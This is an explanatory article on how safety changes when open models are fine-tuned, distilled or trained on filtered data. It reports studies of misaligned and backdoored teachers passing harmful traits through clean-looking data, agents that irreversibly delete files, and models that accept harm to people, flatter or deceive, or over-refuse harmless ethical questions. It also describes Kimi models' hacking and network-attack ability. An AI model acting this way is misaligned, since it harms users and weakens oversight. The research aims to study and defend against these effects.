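A negative number means the models improved. The loss of safety shrinks by more than a third, and the loss on cyberattacks nearly disappears. Much of the remaining loss comes from one model, which lost 14.2 points. Its scores on three of the four measures resemble the earlier model's, so it may not be derived from the Instruct model either. The other six lost an average of 1.3 points, though one of them, Vikhr, a general assistant from a Russian project, gained 6.2.

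The four forks of Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B showed no loss of safety on average, but they refused more harmless requests than the original model did. Fine-tuning evidently does not always weaken safety training, and a developer cannot predict the effect just from knowing that a model was fine-tuned. In the Llama group, general ability fell more, and more consistently, than safety did.

The researchers also built a repair that relies on forks being close to their base model. They compared how the safe base model processes harmful and harmless requests, and used the difference to compute one small adjustment to the weights. They then added the same adjustment to every fork of that base without retraining any of them. On the Llama group, it raised the safety score by about 8.5 points, more than the forks had lost, with little effect on general ability or on harmless requests. It also improved safety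 on the Qwen group, but general ability and responses to harmless requests suffered more. The adjustment would be very unlikely to work on so many forks if fine-tuning had thoroughly rearranged their networks.

### Finding a model's real parent

A repair like this works only if the developer knows which base a fork came from, and developers can't be sure of that from Hugging Face's unverified labels. Ogawa and colleagues note that a label can be wrong without dishonesty, for instance when someone uploads a copy of somebody else's model and leaves the field blank. A company that pays a contractor to fine-tune a model may also see only the finished model's answers and have no way to tell which base the contractor used.

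They propose a test that needs no access to the weights. Fine-tuning on a set of examples makes those examples more probable to the model, and its descendants inherit part of the increase. For two models f and m and a task τ, the researchers calculate

δ_τ(f → m) = average of [ S_m(x, y) − S_f(x, y) ],

where S_m(x, y) is the average log-probability per token that model m gives to the answer y for the prompt x. If m is a child of f that somebody fine-tuned on medical questions, δ should be large for medical questions and near zero for everything else. Swapping the two models reverses the sign, which reveals which is the parent. A program then finds the family tree that best fits all the pairs.

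The method identified the right parent for 74% of models when the researchers had the actual training examples. Random guessing would succeed about 17% of the time in a family of seven, the usual size in their experiments. But they assumed they knew every task used for fine-tuning and could test every member of the family. Neither is realistic for Qwen, which has more than 150,000 derivatives. The method also needs the model's output probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide.

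Keeping better records would take less work than investigating a model's origins, but developers would also have to consult the records. Nguyen and colleagues analysed how programmers load flagged models in 817 software projects and found no recurring pattern of code checking where the model came from.

### Testing the base does not clear the fork

A safety evaluation applies to the weights, format and settings that the testers used. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, argue that a base model can pass an evaluation that some of its derivatives would fail, and that nobody has to test those derivatives before people use them. They cite studies in which researchers undid a model's safety training for a few hundred dollars. Toh and Jain conclude that developers should not publish the weights of the most capable models, a larger claim that depends on how one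 values the benefits of open models.

R1 1776 passed Perplexity's test in one format but would have failed it in another. The Llama forks ranged from 14 points less safe than their parent to 6 points safer. Some protections are outside the network, such as filters that screen a model's inputs and outputs. An evaluation of a complete product may attribute a filter's protection to the model, but a developer who downloads only the weights does not get the filter.

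Testing the base model is still useful. If testers find that it has dangerous knowledge, its forks probably have it too, since fine-tuning seldom removes knowledge. But if the base reliably refuses to share that knowledge, testers have learned much less about the forks. The maker of a fork can therefore use the base's failures as a list of things to check, but has to repeat the tests that the base passed. Ariane's engineers likewise needed to retest guidance software that had passed every test on an earlier rocket.

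Repeating the tests need not take much work. Microsoft's two main tests of behaviour used about 3,600 prompts. Perplexity could have caught the return of the refusals by running its existing 1,000 prompts on the version it was about to sell. It is harder to choose tests for side effects that nobody expects, such as weaker mathematics in one language.

### When a modifier becomes a provider under EU law

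The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to document their models for regulators and for companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data, among other duties. These duties took effect in August 2025, and the Act scheduled the European Commission's enforcement powers to begin in August 2026.

The Act does not specify how much a developer must change a model to become the provider of a new one. The Commission proposed a test in guidelines published in July 2025. A modifier becomes a provider if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indication is that the modification used more than a third of the computation that went into training the original model. If the modifier cannot find out or estimate the original amount, the guidelines substitute a third of a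 fixed legal threshold. The new provider's duties cover only the modification, so the provider must document its own training and data but not the original developer's.

By this test, the R1 forks were far below the threshold. Microsoft's fine-tuning used 0.05% of the computation of V3's training by the generous estimate above, or about 1/700 of the threshold. Composer 2 exceeded the threshold. If Cursor supplied three quarters of the total computation, it used three times as much as the original training, or nine times the threshold.

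Composer 2 might even reach a higher category. As Toh and Jain note, the Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A common rule of thumb allows six operations per token for each weight that the model uses, which gives

6 × 32.6 billion × 15.5 trillion ≈ 3 × 10²⁴

for Kimi K2. If K2.5 took at least as much and was a quarter of the total, Composer 2 took about 1.2 × 10²⁵ or more. This is a rough estimate from a company's rounded figure. Cursor could also argue that a model for programming is not general-purpose. Sanger has said that it cannot write poems or help with taxes.

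Computation is easy to measure but is a poor guide to safety. A developer can weaken a model's safety training using a tiny fraction of the threshold amount of computation, without taking on the duties of a general-purpose model provider. Those duties may apply, however, to a developer who exceeds the threshold by retraining a model extensively to remove a dangerous flaw. The EU AI Act has separate rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment, under which a company can become a system's provider by substantially modifying it or changing its purpose, but these rules do not cover most ordinary modified versions of open models.

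The rule could discourage redesign, but the ordinary duties are probably too light to matter much. DeepSeek put the cost of V3's final training run at about $5.6 million, so a modifier would have to spend nearly $2 million on computation to reach a third of that amount. A company with that budget can afford to document its work. The threshold of 10²⁵ operations is a stronger deterrent, because a provider above it must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. A developer close to the threshold has a reason to stop training early, even if more training would make the model safer.

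## Distillation: copying a model through its outputs

Perplexity and Microsoft could modify DeepSeek-R1 because DeepSeek had published its weights. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their strongest models secret but sell the models' answers, and another developer can train a student model on the answers of one of these teacher models. In experiments, students acquired preferences and unsafe habits that nobody could find in the training text.

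### From a teacher's answers to a student's weights

Distillation usually has four steps:

1. The developer collects prompts, such as mathematics problems or programming tasks.
2. The teacher answers them, often with its reasoning written out.
3. The developer discards unsuitable answers, such as wrong solutions or harmful advice.
4. The developer fine-tunes the student on the rest.

Copying a worked solution takes much less compute than having a model attempt a hard problem many times until it succeeds. Companies also distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, as DeepSeek did with R1.

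An outsider normally sees only the words the teacher outputs, but the teacher's owner can also copy the probabilities behind them. Suppose a teacher completes "The animal in the photo is a" with "dog" 70% of the time, "wolf" 25% and "fox" 5%. A sampled answer contains only one of these words, while the probabilities show how likely each one was. In a third method, the student generates its own answers and the teacher only scores them.

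### The dispute over unauthorised distillation

In 2026 distillation became a dispute between the United States and China. In February Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic considers distillation legitimate in general but said that these companies had broken its terms of service and regional restrictions. It later accused seven Chinese companies and attributed more than 151 million exchanges to Alibaba alone, according to Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026). RANE's *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Companies of Distillation* (2026) reports that three US security agencies accused six companies on 8 September. China's Ministry of Commerce called the charges groundless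 the next day. It described distillation as a common and neutral technique and said that US companies had distilled many Chinese models, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* notes that nobody has independently published the server logs or training data behind the most recent accusations.

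The US agencies also advised American companies to alter their models' answers subtly when they suspect malicious distillation, MeriTalk reports. The copier would then inherit defects that ordinary customers never see. Soviet physicists guarded against a similar trap by checking the stolen bomb design themselves. An AI developer can check a copied solution to a mathematics problem fairly easily, but a copied judgement or habit is much harder to check.

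Anthropic argues that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. This is clearly true of filters that run outside the network. It is less obvious whether distilled models learn the original's cautious behavior, and the experimental evidence is mixed.

### A preference for owls

The best-known experiment began with a model that had a preference for owls. Cloud, Le and colleagues first described it in *Subliminal Learning* in July 2025, and *Nature* published the full study in April 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*.

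Researchers instructed OpenAI's GPT-4.1, the teacher, to love owls and then asked it to produce sequences of numbers. A filter discarded any answer that broke a strict format, leaving only lists such as "285, 574, 384". The researchers fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4.1, the student, on these lists and asked it about its favourite animal. They repeated the experiment with other animals and with trees. Students named the teacher's favourite more than 60% of the time, according to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026).

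Students of a teacher with no preference named the same animal or tree only 12% of the time. Training on numbers does not by itself make a model prefer owls, so the preference must have come from the teacher. Cloud and colleagues call this transfer *subliminal learning*.

The researchers looked for the preference in the data by reading many examples by hand, asking AI models to classify them, and putting examples into a model's prompt instead of training the model on them. None of these methods reliably revealed it.

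A more worrying version of the experiment used a *misaligned* teacher, one with harmful tendencies. The researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, but students still learned to give harmful answers. The same happened when the teacher, which had been fine-tuned on insecure code, wrote out its reasoning on mathematics problems and the filter kept only correct, harmless solutions. Students of harmless teachers did not become misaligned.

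A love of owls is much simpler than most traits that matter for safety, and the researchers do not know exactly how the numbers transmit it. They did find that the teacher and student usually had to be based on the same model. Numbers from a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano, a smaller OpenAI model, changed a student based on the same model but not one based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5. The exception was GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which passed preferences to each other. The researchers think OpenAI probably trained both from the same earlier version.

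### Why the starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps to explain this condition. Suppose a teacher and a student start with identical weights, and the teacher's weights then change slightly. If the student takes one small enough training step towards the teacher's outputs, that step will not move its weights away from the teacher's, whatever inputs the developer uses. For a student that minimises its squared error, a simplified version is

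Δ_S · Δ_T ≈ η ‖J Δ_T‖² ≥ 0.

Here Δ_T is the teacher's change from the shared starting point, Δ_S is the student's step, and η is a small positive number that sets the step's size. J measures how much each output changes when each weight changes. A positive product on the left means the teacher and student have moved in broadly the same direction. The right-hand side is a square multiplied by a positive number, so it cannot be negative. The choice of inputs affects J, and therefore the size of the product, but cannot reverse its sign. This is why a student trained on lists of numbers can acquire a trait that has nothing to do with numbers.

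For example, suppose a tiny network multiplies two inputs by two weights and adds the results. The teacher and student both start with weights of 0, and the teacher's then move to 3 and 1. For the inputs 1 and −2, the teacher outputs 3 − 2 = 1 and the student outputs 0. Closing this gap moves the student's weights in proportion to 1 and −2. The student's second weight moves away from the teacher's, but the dot product of the two sets of weight changes is still positive, because it is proportional to 3 × 1 + 1 × (−2) = 1.

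So the theorem doesn't guarantee that any particular trait will pass to the student. It also covers only one small step, whereas the students in the owl experiment took many steps and learned from sampled text. If the two networks start from different weights, J differs between them, so the right-hand side is no longer a square and the product can be negative.

The researchers found the same effect in a small network that recognises handwritten digits. The student learned to recognise them without seeing a digit or any of the teacher's scores for the ten digits.

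### Unsafe habits in cleaned records

An AI agent acts through tools, such as commands that archive or delete a file. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (Dang, Xie and Younis, 2026) tested whether dangerous habits in using tools also pass to students. The researchers trained a small Llama model to delete things, using 150 tasks where deletion was the right response. This teacher then wrote 400 plans for harmless tasks, such as listing files. The researchers discarded every plan that named a destructive tool or matched any of 25 word patterns, such as "wipe" and "trash", and trained a fresh copy of the Llama model on the rest.

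They then gave the student 100 ambiguous tasks, such as handling a suspicious file that it could either delete or flag for review. The student's first action was destructive in 35.5% of trials, compared with 1.2% for the original model. In a simulated system that carried out the commands, 33.9% of the student's attempts destroyed something irreversibly, compared with 6.4% for the original.

The teacher's habit of deleting things explains only part of this. The researchers trained another teacher on the same 150 tasks but replaced each deletion with a reversible action. In the simulated system, that teacher's student still destroyed something in 11.2% of its attempts, so the habit itself accounts for about 23 percentage points. Students rarely destroyed anything when the prompt forbade it.

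The rate varied widely across three repetitions of the main experiment, at 59.8%, 8.8% and 37.8%. Qwen students averaged 25.5%, compared with 16.2% for an untrained Qwen, but one of the three Qwen repetitions gave only 3.6%, so this is weak evidence that the habit crosses between model families. In an earlier, smaller test, a Qwen student picked up its Llama teacher's usual command for changing file permissions. It tried that command first in 45% of cases, while the original Qwen never did.

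The filter may have helped pass the deletion habit to the student. It removed between 39% and 84% of the deletion-prone teacher's plans but almost none of the other teachers'. Some kinds of task therefore disappeared from the training data, and the student might have learned from the gaps. An inspector reading one plan at a time would find nothing wrong. The gaps cannot fully explain the result, because the habit also passed between larger models when the filter kept most of their plans.

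### Imprinting between model families

Traits may pass between model families more easily through ordinary answers than through numbers. In *Imprinting*, published in October 2026, Tang and Yen used 22 scenarios to train one version of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B to accept a risk of harm to people and another to avoid it. Both versions then answered thousands of science and general reasoning questions unrelated to safety. The researchers kept only the questions that both had answered correctly and trained smaller models on the answers.

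They tested the students with ManagerBench, in which an AI agent must choose between achieving its assigned goal and avoiding harm to people. The table shows how often each model avoided the harm. Granite is an IBM model, so its result tests transfer between families more clearly than Qwen2.5's does.

| Harm avoidance (%) | Harm-accepting version | Harm-avoiding version | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
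| The teachers themselves | 24.9 | 56.3 | 31.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B students | 31.0 | 58.7 | 27.7 |
| Granite-4.1-8B students | 28.0 | 51.5 | 23.5 |

The Granite students reproduced about three quarters of the gap between their teachers, and the Qwen2.5 students almost nine tenths. Both groups also got better at the kind of questions they had trained on, so a developer who checked only their skills would have been satisfied with both. A pair of teachers made from a Mistral model had less influence and hardly affected the Granite students. The choice of teacher made no consistent difference to how often students refused openly harmful requests.

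Tang and Yen found part of the signal in about 2% of the tokens, where the two teachers would have chosen different next words after the same text. Many were ordinary words such as "how" and "rather". When the researchers left these tokens out of training, the gap fell to 19.6 points for Qwen2.5 and 9.5 for Granite. Leaving out the same number of random tokens did not consistently reduce the gap.

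Rewriting the answers did not remove the influence either. Three models paraphrased them, and the researchers trained three students on each version. In all nine combinations, the student of the harm-avoiding teacher still avoided harm more often. One explanation, which nobody has tested directly, is that word choice and reasoning style can influence any language model, whereas patterns in random-looking numbers may influence only a model closely related to the teacher.

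Later safety training helped or backfired depending on the method. *Preference training*, which shows a model a better and a worse answer to the same prompt, raised harm avoidance in the harm-accepting teacher's students from 31.0% to 39.3% for Qwen2.5 and from 28.0% to 65.5% for Granite. Students of the unmodified Qwen3-32B reached 52.1% and 72.5% after the same training, so the bad teacher's influence remained. But after preference training, the harm-accepting teacher's Granite student avoided harm more often than the unmodified teacher's Granite student had before safety training (44.7%). Fine-tuning on safety examples alone reduced harm avoidance to less than 8% in every student tested.

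A teacher can influence a student without writing any of its training text. When Tang and Yen's students wrote their own answers and the teachers only scored them, the students still shifted towards their teacher's attitude to harm. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, found that scoring passed on misalignment more strongly than training on the teacher's text, at least when both models started from the same weights. Changing the prompts altered how much misalignment the student inherited, but the teacher determined where it was strongest. For example, a teacher misaligned on tutoring tasks would mostly affect the student's tutoring. An aligned teacher could also restore a misaligned student's good behaviour, so developers can use distillation to repair a model.

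### Broad traits and rare triggers

Some properties pass to students much less easily. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, also from October, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) compared the transfer of test knowledge with that of a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a certain trigger. They trained some teachers on one of two sets of science questions, GPQA or ARC-Challenge, and others to refuse any request that contained the trigger. Each teacher then taught students through number sequences or ordinary text, using either sampled answers or full probabilities. The table gives averages over four Qwen and Gemma students.

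| | Before | Sampled numbers | Sampled text | Probabilities, numbers | Probabilities, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA score (%) | 26.3 | 29.4 | 31.1 | 28.2 | 31.1 |
| ARC-Challenge score (%) | 72.7 | 75.1 | 75.9 | 74.7 | 75.2 |
| Refusals with the trigger (%) | 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 5.0 | 57.5 |

The backdoored teachers refused at least 99% of requests with this trigger, but students trained on their sampled answers learned almost nothing of the backdoor. Students trained on the teachers' full probabilities for ordinary text learned much more of it, and one Gemma student refused 85.5% of the time. Unlike a broad trait, which affects many of a teacher's word choices, a backdoor affects almost none until the trigger appears. It may still slightly alter the probabilities of words that the teacher doesn't choose.

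The result for the backdoor is clearer than the result for test knowledge. On the 198-question GPQA test, sampled numbers improved scores by an average of only about six questions. In a control, the smallest Qwen student gained seven questions after learning from the numbers of a teacher that had seen the test, but it still gained four when the teacher had not. The evidence from ARC-Challenge is better, because the same student got about 100 more of the 1,172 questions right when its teacher had seen the test than when it had not. But the Gemma students hardly improved on ARC-Challenge, and the researchers ran most of the experiments only once.

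Dang and colleagues found a similar result when they trained a teacher model to delete things only after a trigger phrase. Its students did not inherit the habit, but this teacher had learned it less thoroughly than the teacher in the main experiment.

A backdoor is a latent defect that somebody planted. A developer who copies a model's weights also copies the backdoor, but one who copies only sampled answers probably will not. A company that distils its own model using full probabilities runs a greater risk of copying the backdoor than an outsider who buys answers. Copying from sampled answers can also lose rare good behaviour. Shubham, Vyas and colleagues (2026), in *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models*, point out that the training answers may contain few examples of ethical judgement, and that a small student may learn the more common patterns instead.

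### What distilled reasoning models kept and lost

These experiments used teachers with deliberately planted traits. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) instead examined published reasoning models, including small ones that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, and compared each with an ordinary assistant of the same family and size.

The distilled models stayed close to the assistants on toxic language, with average scores of 20.3% and 17.7%. They protected privacy better, revealing personal information 49.7% of the time when examples in the prompt encouraged it, compared with 96.5% for the assistants. But 10.5% of their answers contained stereotypes, compared with 4.9% for the assistants. They also refused 32% of harmless ethical questions, while the assistants refused almost none. On prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, the safety score fell from 80%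 to 20%.

Other ways of making reasoning models had different side effects. Fine-tuning on written reasoning raised the toxicity score to 41.9%, and reinforcement learning raised stereotyping to 14.4%. Of the three methods, distillation had the mildest effect on toxicity, but a developer could not have predicted all its safety gains and losses from one test.

The comparison cannot show which of these flaws came from R1. Kini and colleagues tested only models with up to 14 billion weights, so they did not measure R1's own stereotyping. Not all the distilled models were built from the assistants they were compared with. DeepSeek built its smallest distilled model from a Qwen model for mathematics, which may never have had the assistant's safety training. Some of the missing caution could therefore predate distillation.

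### Copying the skills without the habits

If skills and unwanted traits pass to students in different ways, a developer might be able to copy only the skills. Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026), in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, tried this with a Qwen teacher that was better at mathematics than its Llama student. They instructed the teacher to love owls, wolves or elephants, as a harmless stand-in for misalignment. The training data was 60% chat and 40% olympiad mathematics, and they removed any answer that mentioned the animal. The preference still passed from Qwen to Llama, another sign that ordinary text can carry traits between model families.

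The researchers then tried several countermeasures, always using 16,000 training examples in total, including repeats.

| Countermeasure | Student names the animal | Mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34% | 77% |
| Rewrite the prompts | 22% | 78% |
| Rewrite the answers in short sections | 11% | 73% |
| Rewrite each answer in one go | 5% | 53% |
| Use 1,000 examples 16 times each | 2% | About the same as with none |

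The preference and the reasoning are hard to separate because the same text carries both, so thoroughly rewriting the teacher's answers damages the reasoning too. Replacing up to a fifth of the teacher's answers with the student's own also reduced both the preference and the gain in mathematics.

Repeating a few examples worked best, perhaps because the student memorised their wording instead of learning the faint pattern common to thousands of them. Repetition may not work as well for other traits. Dang and colleagues trained their students for four passes over 64 to 245 plans, and most still acquired the habit of deleting things. The students shared a base model with their teacher, which may have made the habit easier to pass on.

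Prasanna and colleagues also tried *inoculation prompting*. They trained the student with an instruction to love the animal, then removed the instruction afterwards. The idea is that the instruction already accounts for the preference during training, so the student does not learn to show it without the instruction. This worked well when the instruction named the exact preference, but a vague instruction about loving animals was much less effective. A developer therefore has to know about a defect to use this method against it.

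Repairing the student afterwards has the same limitation. Shubham and colleagues developed a method that needs neither the teacher nor the original training data. It uses pairs of good and bad answers to adjust the student, and separate ordinary text to limit the damage to its skills. On three small GPT-2 models, it improved a measure of ethical judgement by 5% to 9% and one of truthfulness by 2% to 5%, and made the models at most 1.6% worse at predicting text. But whoever writes the pairs must already know what is wrong with the student.

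## Redesigning AI for safety: filtered training data and non-agentic systems

Developers can repair a copied model only if they know what is wrong with it. Those who train their own can act earlier, by choosing what it learns or by building a different kind of system. Some have kept the usual architecture but removed text about dangerous subjects from the training data. Moonshot did this for Kimi K3.1 Pro, and the model became less capable at hacking, though it was still good at it. The Canadian researcher Yoshua Bengio wants to go further and build an AI that explains and predicts but pursues no goals. His organisation, LawZero, has published a mathematical case for the design and plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

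### How to filter training data

Knowledge from pretraining, the first stage of training, is hard to remove later, so filtering the training data is meant to keep unwanted knowledge out from the start. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this on biology related to weapons. In place of truly dangerous information, it used closely related but fairly harmless facts about viruses and laboratory methods.

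Their full procedure had four steps:

1. A language model read 24,453 documents on the unwanted subject and listed their key terms.
2. A program searched the training data for these terms and set aside every document that contained at least two of them. About 92% of the documents passed.
3. A small classifier read the documents set aside and estimated how likely each was to be about the unwanted subject. It had learned to do this from about 198,000 labelled examples. The program discarded any document that scored above a chosen threshold.
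4. The researchers trained a new model from scratch on the remaining text.

Searching for words takes little computation. The classifier had to read only a small part of the data and used less than 1% as much computation as training the model.

The team also tried a filter that skipped the classifier and discarded every document with two key terms. In the last part of training, which used more carefully chosen text, this removed 9.36% of the documents, compared with 4.96% when the classifier made the final decision. The classifier therefore kept about 47% of the documents that the word search had flagged. If its judgements were right, a word search alone discards almost one harmless document for every harmful one. The researchers accepted this loss for the whole of pretraining because they would rather lose some useful biology than miss a dangerous document.

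### What the filtered models lacked

Each model had 6.9 billion weights and trained on 550 billion tokens, far less than a leading model. The researchers stopped at that size because the unfiltered model could already answer half the questions in a standard test of the unwanted biology.

That test was easy to game. It offers four answers to each question, so guessing should score 25%, but always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. The researchers therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. They also made a harder version in which the model rated each answer separately and could not compare them. On this version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Outside biology, their scores on general knowledge, common sense and reading did not fall.

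The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens about the subject, over about 10,000 training steps. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with the best safeguards added after pretraining. One such safeguard was *circuit breaking*, which trains a model so that harmful text disrupts its internal processing.

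| Test | Filtering | Circuit breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | Reduced the score | Reduced it slightly more |
| Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles | Kept working | Soon stopped working |
| Fine-tuning on the missing subject | Held up best | Failed much sooner |
| Prompt that contains the answer | Did not help | Made the answer hard to use |
| Fine-tuning and a prompt with the answer | Did not help | Did not help |

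The result for Wikipedia matters most for ordinary forks, because a company that fine-tunes a model on its own harmless documents can accidentally destroy circuit breaking but cannot restore knowledge the model never had.

Filtering may not stop a determined attacker. The 305 million tokens were only about 0.06% of the original training text, and each attack took 17 hours on two chips. Anyone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning can probably run many more. O'Brien and colleagues think good training material would be harder to get than computing power. The harmless stand-in documents and their tests cost more than $200,000 to produce, and dangerous ones would require rarer expertise. Nobody has measured how much such material an attacker would need.

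Filtering also fails when somebody supplies the missing information. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers. With the summary in the prompt, the filtered models answered about as well as the unfiltered one. An AI agent that can search the web could find such information itself. An attacker who can find the information could also read it without a model, so a filtered model adds less danger than one that already knows the subject. It could still save an untrained person a lot of work.

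The team also tried teaching the models false biology, which it expected to protect them better than leaving a gap in their knowledge. It had another AI write erroneous versions of the 24,453 documents used to compile the list of key terms. Training on these versions often raised the filtered models' scores on the dangerous subject instead. The researchers suspect that it made the models familiar enough with biology to guess well.

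### Knowledge and habits

Filtering seems to work better for removing knowledge than for preventing bad habits. When other teams removed toxic and harmful text from training data and then taught their models to refuse harmful requests, some of the models were easier to attack than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a precise scientific fact appears in few documents, so a filter can catch most of them, while a model can learn to be rude or obliging from almost any text. The owl experiments also suggest this, since student models picked up a preference from lists of numbers that no reader could have flagged.

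Filtering has also had mixed results in keeping knowledge out of models. Casper and colleagues note that it has worked for whole fields of science but not for narrower topics, and that one attempt on OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss failed. They also consider it unclear whether larger models, which learn more from each document, need stricter filters. Finding out could be expensive, because a developer may not discover that a filter has failed until the end of a long training run.

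Only a developer who trains a model from scratch can filter its training data this way. Perplexity and Microsoft could not have done it to DeepSeek-R1, because R1 had already learned from its data. But if the maker of a popular base model filters its data, thousands of forks start without the filtered knowledge. Although the makers of those forks can remove a trained refusal by accident, they would have to add the missing knowledge deliberately.

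### Less hacking skill in Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot tried a similar redesign on a far larger model, K3.1 Pro, in October 2026. During development, it found that material about hacking had become mixed into mid-training and reinforcement learning, according to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*. Mid-training comes after the main pretraining, and the reinforcement learning included tasks in finding software flaws. Moonshot removed the hacking material from both stages and kept general programming.

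The company measured the effect by comparing K3.1 Pro with a similar version that lacked these safeguards. Each had to find and exploit software flaws in a controlled environment. K3.1 Pro scored 81.0% and the other version 90.5%, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. The previous model had scored 33%, according to TNW's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026).

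Removing the material doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but this effect was small compared with the progress since the previous model. With the filter, the score rose by 48 points instead of 57.5, about a sixth less.

British and American government institutes tested the previous model, Kimi K3, and found that its safeguards did not stop it from developing attacks, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. In a simulated break-in to a company network, it completed 17 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* quotes the institutes' conclusion that K3 could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" by itself once someone directed it and gave it access to the network. K3.1 Pro can probably do more, since it scored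 far higher on Moonshot's test.

### Is the remaining skill a defect?

Some of K3.1 Pro's hacking skill is probably inseparable from its programming skill. A programmer repairing a memory error and an attacker exploiting it both have to understand how a hostile input could trigger it. Moonshot argues that open models help organisations inspect their own software, including old systems that nobody else maintains. For those users, finding flaws is one of the model's functions. Exploiting flaws is less useful, though a defender sometimes has to exploit one to prove it is real.

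The filter may also have missed a lot. The News International mentions filtering only in the two later stages of training, so the model could have learned about hacking during pretraining if text on the subject remained in that data. O'Brien's team, by contrast, filtered the data from the start of pretraining.

A developer could tell these explanations apart by training several small models with increasingly strict filters. If hacking and programming depend on the same knowledge, stricter filters would lower the scores for both. If the first filter let too much hacking material through, a stricter one would lower the hacking score without affecting ordinary programming. Separate scores for finding, repairing and exploiting flaws would also help, because Moonshot's 81% combines finding with exploiting. Casper and colleagues list this overlap between attack and defence among the unsolved problems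 of filtering.

According to The Indian Express, Moonshot wanted only to avoid publishing a model that could do more in hacking than the best AI already can. K3.1 Pro can meet that standard and still be very good at hacking, as long as other available models are better. The standard also loosens as other models improve. The weights are now public, so anyone can fine-tune the model on the kind of material that Moonshot removed. The model's scores do not show how quickly this would restore the lost skill.

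### An AI that predicts but does not act

Filtering leaves the rest of the training method unchanged. A model still learns to imitate human text and then to produce answers that people approve of. Bengio thinks this method is the main problem. Imitation can teach a model human drives such as self-preservation, and training for approval can teach it to flatter or deceive. He and his co-authors call the result *implicit agency*, meaning that the system pursues goals nobody gave it.

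*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed building Scientist AI, a system that tries only to understand the world. Researchers could use it to develop hypotheses, and companies could use it as a guardrail that checks what other AI systems are about to do. It might also help people build more powerful AI safely. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) then worked out the design in mathematical detail.

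The first change is to have a program label most human writing in the training data as claims and record who made each one. "The drug works" would become "the manufacturer wrote that the drug works". Only direct measurements, proofs and similar evidence would enter the data as plain facts. The system would then have to explain why the manufacturer wrote the sentence, and one possible reason among others is that the drug works.

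Its answers are meant to approximate the probability of a statement X given all the evidence E, which Bayes' rule defines as

P(X | E) = P(E | X) × P(X) / P(E).

For example, suppose 30% of new drugs work. Manufacturers praise 95% of the drugs that work and 80% of those that don't. These figures are invented. After reading the manufacturer's claim, the system should put the probability that the drug works at

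0.95 × 0.3 / (0.95 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.7) ≈ 34%,

hardly more than before. A trial that succeeds for 80% of working drugs and only 5% of useless ones would raise the probability from 30% to 87%. An ordinary language model might just repeat the praise, because sentences like it are common.

The other main change is to the training. Under Bengio's rule of *consequence invariance*, developers must never reward the predictor for what happens after people act on its predictions. If they trained it on whether its forecasts of bank failures came true, it could learn to issue alarming forecasts, because these make customers withdraw their money, which causes the failures. The rule lets developers add the bank's later history to the data for a future version, but not use it to choose between versions of the current one.

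The predictor may still estimate the effects of its own forecasts. A bank might have a 5% chance of failing if the forecast is 5% and a 90% chance if the forecast is 90%, so either forecast would be accurate. Separate software would then choose between the two by a stated rule, such as preferring the safer one. That choice would affect what happens to the bank, but an auditor could inspect the rule in the code.

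The same software would contain the guardrail. Before it releases an answer, it asks the predictor how likely a specified harm H is with and without the release, and it withholds the answer if

logit P(H | release) − logit P(H | withhold) ≥ α,

where logit p = log(p / (1 − p)) and α is a limit that the designers set. If releasing an answer would raise the probability of harm from 0.1% to 0.3%, the difference is about 1.1. This arrangement assumes that saying nothing is the safe choice, which is not always true in medicine, for instance.

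### The argument for its safety

A predictor could follow all these rules and still turn out dangerous by accident. Bengio and colleagues therefore try to show that this is very unlikely. They prove that, at any point in training,

P(dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R.

When untrained networks are grouped by how far their answers are from the ideal ones, R is the largest share of dangerous networks in any group. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If one network in a trillion were dangerous and training made such networks a thousand times more common, the probability of training producing a dangerous network would be at most one in a billion.

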